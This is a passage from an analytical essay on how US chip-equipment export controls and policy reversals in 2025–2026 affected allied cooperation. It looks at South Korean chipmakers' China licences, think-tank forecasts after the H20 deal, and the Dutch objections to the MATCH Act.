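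This is the clearest case in 2025 of Washington taking back something it had given to an ally's companies. Unlike in the H20 case, American policy became stricter. The Korean firms could still get machines, but they could no longer plan several years ahead with confidence. Both now need annual American licences to install American equipment in China, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary by the Russian newspaper Kommersant of a Reuters report from October 2026. Executives at both companies said openly that geopolitical tension was hurting their business there. Both were still upgrading their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory chips, and Samsung said it was doing so in close cooperation with Washington. BIS's stated opposition to upgrades therefore seems to leave room for negotiation.

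SK Hynix ran into that opposition in November. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, writes that the company was considering a $45 billion investment in New York and planned to fund part of it by making more flash memory at its plant in Dalian. The plan required American machines, which the Commerce Department was reluctant to approve because they might expand or upgrade the Chinese site. The delay also threatened a tax incentive with a year-end deadline, according to Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*.

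Lee argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it is trying to attract. The argument is sound, but the Dalian dispute is poor evidence of inconsistency over time, since BIS was applying the policy it had announced fifteen months earlier. The problem is that two American aims conflict, because SK Hynix would help pay for a factory in the United States with profits from a factory that Washington wants to keep small. Within days, China's state-run Global Times covered the case and urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

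Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*, reports that both companies have tested etching machines from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, for possible use in their Chinese factories as a hedge against tighter American controls. If they move orders to AMEC, it will gain two demanding customers at the expense of American and Japanese toolmakers. But the tests began about two years before the August 2026 report, while Biden was president and the companies still had their standing permission. The cancellation of that permission therefore cannot have prompted the tests, though it may have encouraged the companies to continue them.

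According to CSIS, China began requiring chip factories in December 2025 to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, which gave them another reason to buy from AMEC. CSIS links the Korean firms' one-year waivers to this requirement, but Washington issues the yearly licences that the firms need for American machines.

South Korean companies wanted permission to continue what they had been doing, which did not involve their government refusing to adopt a control. The government joined Pax Silica before the Dutch did.

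### The argument that allies would stop cooperating

The best-known warnings came in the weeks after the H20 decision. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had run a war game in which teams played governments in future trade conflicts with the United States. At an event covered in Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*, Emily Kilcrease, who directs the think tank's economic security programme, said that when the American team gave up reducing its dependence on China to get a deal with Beijing, the other teams "froze" their own efforts. She thought Japan and the Netherlands, after years of American requests on chip equipment, would now have to ask how durable the American position was.

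Kilcrease added that it was an open question how far the game would carry over to the real world. The players could see the incentives clearly, but they had no control lists, no officials to maintain them, and no security reasons of their own for restricting China. All three make a real government slower to change course in either direction.

Chatham House, a British think tank, drew a similar conclusion from the 15 percent deal. Successive American administrations had persuaded the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to accept lost sales and Chinese anger by arguing that certain technology endangered security. If a company could sell such technology by paying a share of its revenue, Washington would find that argument harder to make next time. Its article also reports that policymakers were quietly worried about pressure on their own firms, such as Washington pushing ASML to set up in the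 United States.

Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis put it more bluntly in a collection of comments that also includes Cytera's. She wrote that the message to the Dutch government and ASML was "you're on your own", and asked why Europeans should give up sales of lithography machines if Washington was willing to sell export licences. She expected them to deal directly with Beijing.

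The H20 deal is weak evidence for these forecasts. Nvidia built the H20 to comply with the rules, and Washington did not offer to sell licences for the equipment it had asked allies to restrict. A Dutch official could reasonably be annoyed by the deal and still see no reason to change the rules for lithography machines. The H200 decision four months later supports the critics better, because that chip was well above the American limit.

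By December 2026 Rostoum's prediction had not come true. The Dutch government had kept its January 2025 controls, joined Pax Silica, and made no known bargain with Beijing to sell more lithography machines. Jack Galloway, another contributor to the collection, had expected relaxed export controls and an opening Chinese market to bring ASML significant growth. ASML's growth came from outside China, and its sales in China fell in 2025.

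Kilcrease's forecast matched events more closely in the Netherlands than in Japan. The Dutch added no new controls after January 2025, which resembles the freeze in her war game, but a simpler explanation may be that Washington had stopped issuing new equipment controls for them to match. Japan extended its controls to equipment containing programmable chips in November 2025 and in October 2026 was consulting on further changes. CSIS also credits the European Union with progress in reducing its dependence on China, including an updated economic security strategy.

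Chatham House's forecast about later requests has the same problem, because the administration is not known to have made a new formal request for equipment controls in 2025 after its servicing talks early that year. Rhodium had predicted that trading partners would avoid firm commitments on economic security that might anger Beijing while a deal between Trump and Xi was possible. The absence of servicing bans fits that prediction, but the Dutch had apparently backed away from a ban months before the H20 affair.

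Rhodium also predicted, as did The Strategist, that Beijing would ask for more once Washington had shown it would negotiate over technology controls. That prediction has held up better. Washington agreed to suspend the affiliates rule as part of the autumn deal with China, which fits the forecast. But the effect was on China's behaviour, and the allies had no part in it.

Park made a more cautious version of the argument in June 2026. He thinks uncertain American signals add to an older problem, that export controls cost some allied economies more than others, and he wants Washington to acknowledge and offset those costs. This explanation fits the evidence better than a sudden loss of trust. A Dutch minister who already had to defend ASML's lost sales would find that harder while Nvidia was getting permission to sell, even if neither fact was decisive alone.

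### Pressure, and doubts about the controls themselves

Others thought Trump could get more out of the allies than Biden had. In *Trump’s Unique Opportunity to Reset Export Control Policy on Semiconductors*, technology lawyer André Brunel argued early in Trump's second term that allies had taken market share from American toolmakers while living under American military protection. He dismissed the concessions Biden's officials won from the Dutch and Japanese as "two thin slices of salami". Brunel wanted Trump to use his willingness to impose steep tariffs and question defence commitments to make allies copy American export controls.

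The premise is partly right, since ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese buyers had more than tripled, according to the select committee's figures. But there is no sign that the threat of tariffs produced any allied equipment controls in 2025. The Dutch and Japanese had announced their new lists before the April tariffs, and the administration did not publicly tie tariff relief to equipment. Brunel's proposal therefore remains largely untried. The closest thing to it is the MATCH Act, which relies on the threat of applying American export law to allied firms instead of raising tariffs on their countries.

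For such pressure to work, an ally has to believe that giving in will end it. Japan's July 2025 trade deal did not inspire that confidence, because the two governments had not put it in writing. Export Compliance Daily quotes a Japanese opposition politician who said that without a document the United States would "keep stretching the deal". Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, called such deals "very fragile" and suspected that the parties understood some basic provisions differently. Kilcrease asked whether Trump would simply raise tariffs again when something else displeased him. An ally that feared this would be reluctant to adopt a permanent export control in exchange for tariff relief.

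CSIS thinks Trump's comments about Japan and his repeated threats to invade a NATO ally have made closer cooperation with Washington harder to defend at home in both countries, especially if it requires changes in the law. It also says allies might fear tariffs, or the loss of weapons and intelligence, if they do not comply. Both effects could be real. A government might quietly refuse a few licences out of fear but be less able to pass a public ban.

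A third group of commentators think the controls are a mistake, so they would not regret a loss of allied support. Christopher Cytera, who contributed to the same collection as Rostoum, considers export controls ineffective in the medium term and counterproductive in the long run, since the target country learns to make the technology itself. On this view, Washington might as well let China buy the chips and collect 15 percent. He cites Huawei, which developed an error-correcting method for 5G phone networks by recruiting the right academics and spending heavily. Like ASML's warning about the MATCH Act, the example is more persuasive for etching and deposition machines than for lithography.

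### The reasons allies have given

Dutch ministers have said they resist American demands because they want to make their own decisions on export controls. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma told the Dutch news agency ANP that export control "simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction" (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). He also said that the US bill affected the core of the Dutch economy and its earning capacity, which was a matter for the Dutch to decide. In Washington the same week, he praised an "excellent cooperative working relationship" and warned against turning it into "cooperation by force" (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*).

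The Dutch government told parliament in May that it had raised objections with Congress and the administration, particularly to the bill's reach beyond American territory. In November, a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told parliament later that month that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

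None of these statements mentions the H20, the H200 or the affiliates rule as a reason to refuse. The Dutch also made much the same case before Trump returned. In 2022 Schreinemacher said her government would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" and would make its own assessment, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*. In September 2024 Dirk Beljaarts, then economy minister, said on a visit to Washington that ASML should be able to do business "as freely as possible", as Psaledakis and Sterling reported. That year ASML's chief executive also called the American-driven restrictions "economically motivated", according to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*.

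Commentators link the Dutch objections to American inconsistency more readily than ministers do. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk commented that Sjoerdsma's insistence on national control is more persuasive "when Washington can't decide what its own policy is". This argument is reasonable, but Sjoerdsma has not made it publicly.

Allied governments' public silence is weak evidence of what they think of US commitments, because a government that depends on American weapons and intelligence has good reason not to call Washington unreliable. The Dutch and Japanese ministries declined even to discuss the servicing talks of early 2025. Japanese officials have said less in public than Dutch officials about American requests, so their views are harder to judge.

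The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act is indirect evidence that the Dutch government cares more about who decides than about how long American policy will last. If it worried mainly that an American president might trade a control away, a law should reassure it more than a BIS regulation, because the administration could not drop a law in a negotiation. The government instead objects to the bill more strongly than it ever objected to BIS's rules. But a bill that threatens ASML would be unwelcome whichever concern mattered more. Allied negotiators could show that durability matters to them by asking Washington to promise that American toolmakers will stay under the same restrictions for as long as allied toolmakers do.

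American reversals did contribute to the quarrel in another way, by helping to persuade Congress to take over. Rhodium predicted in July 2025 that Congress would push back harder if Trump kept compromising on national security in his dealings with China. CSIS sees the export-control bills of 2026 as a sign of this dissatisfaction with the administration's approach to China, and also with the Commerce Department's slow pace. Congress chose a method that the Dutch found much harder to accept than a request from BIS.
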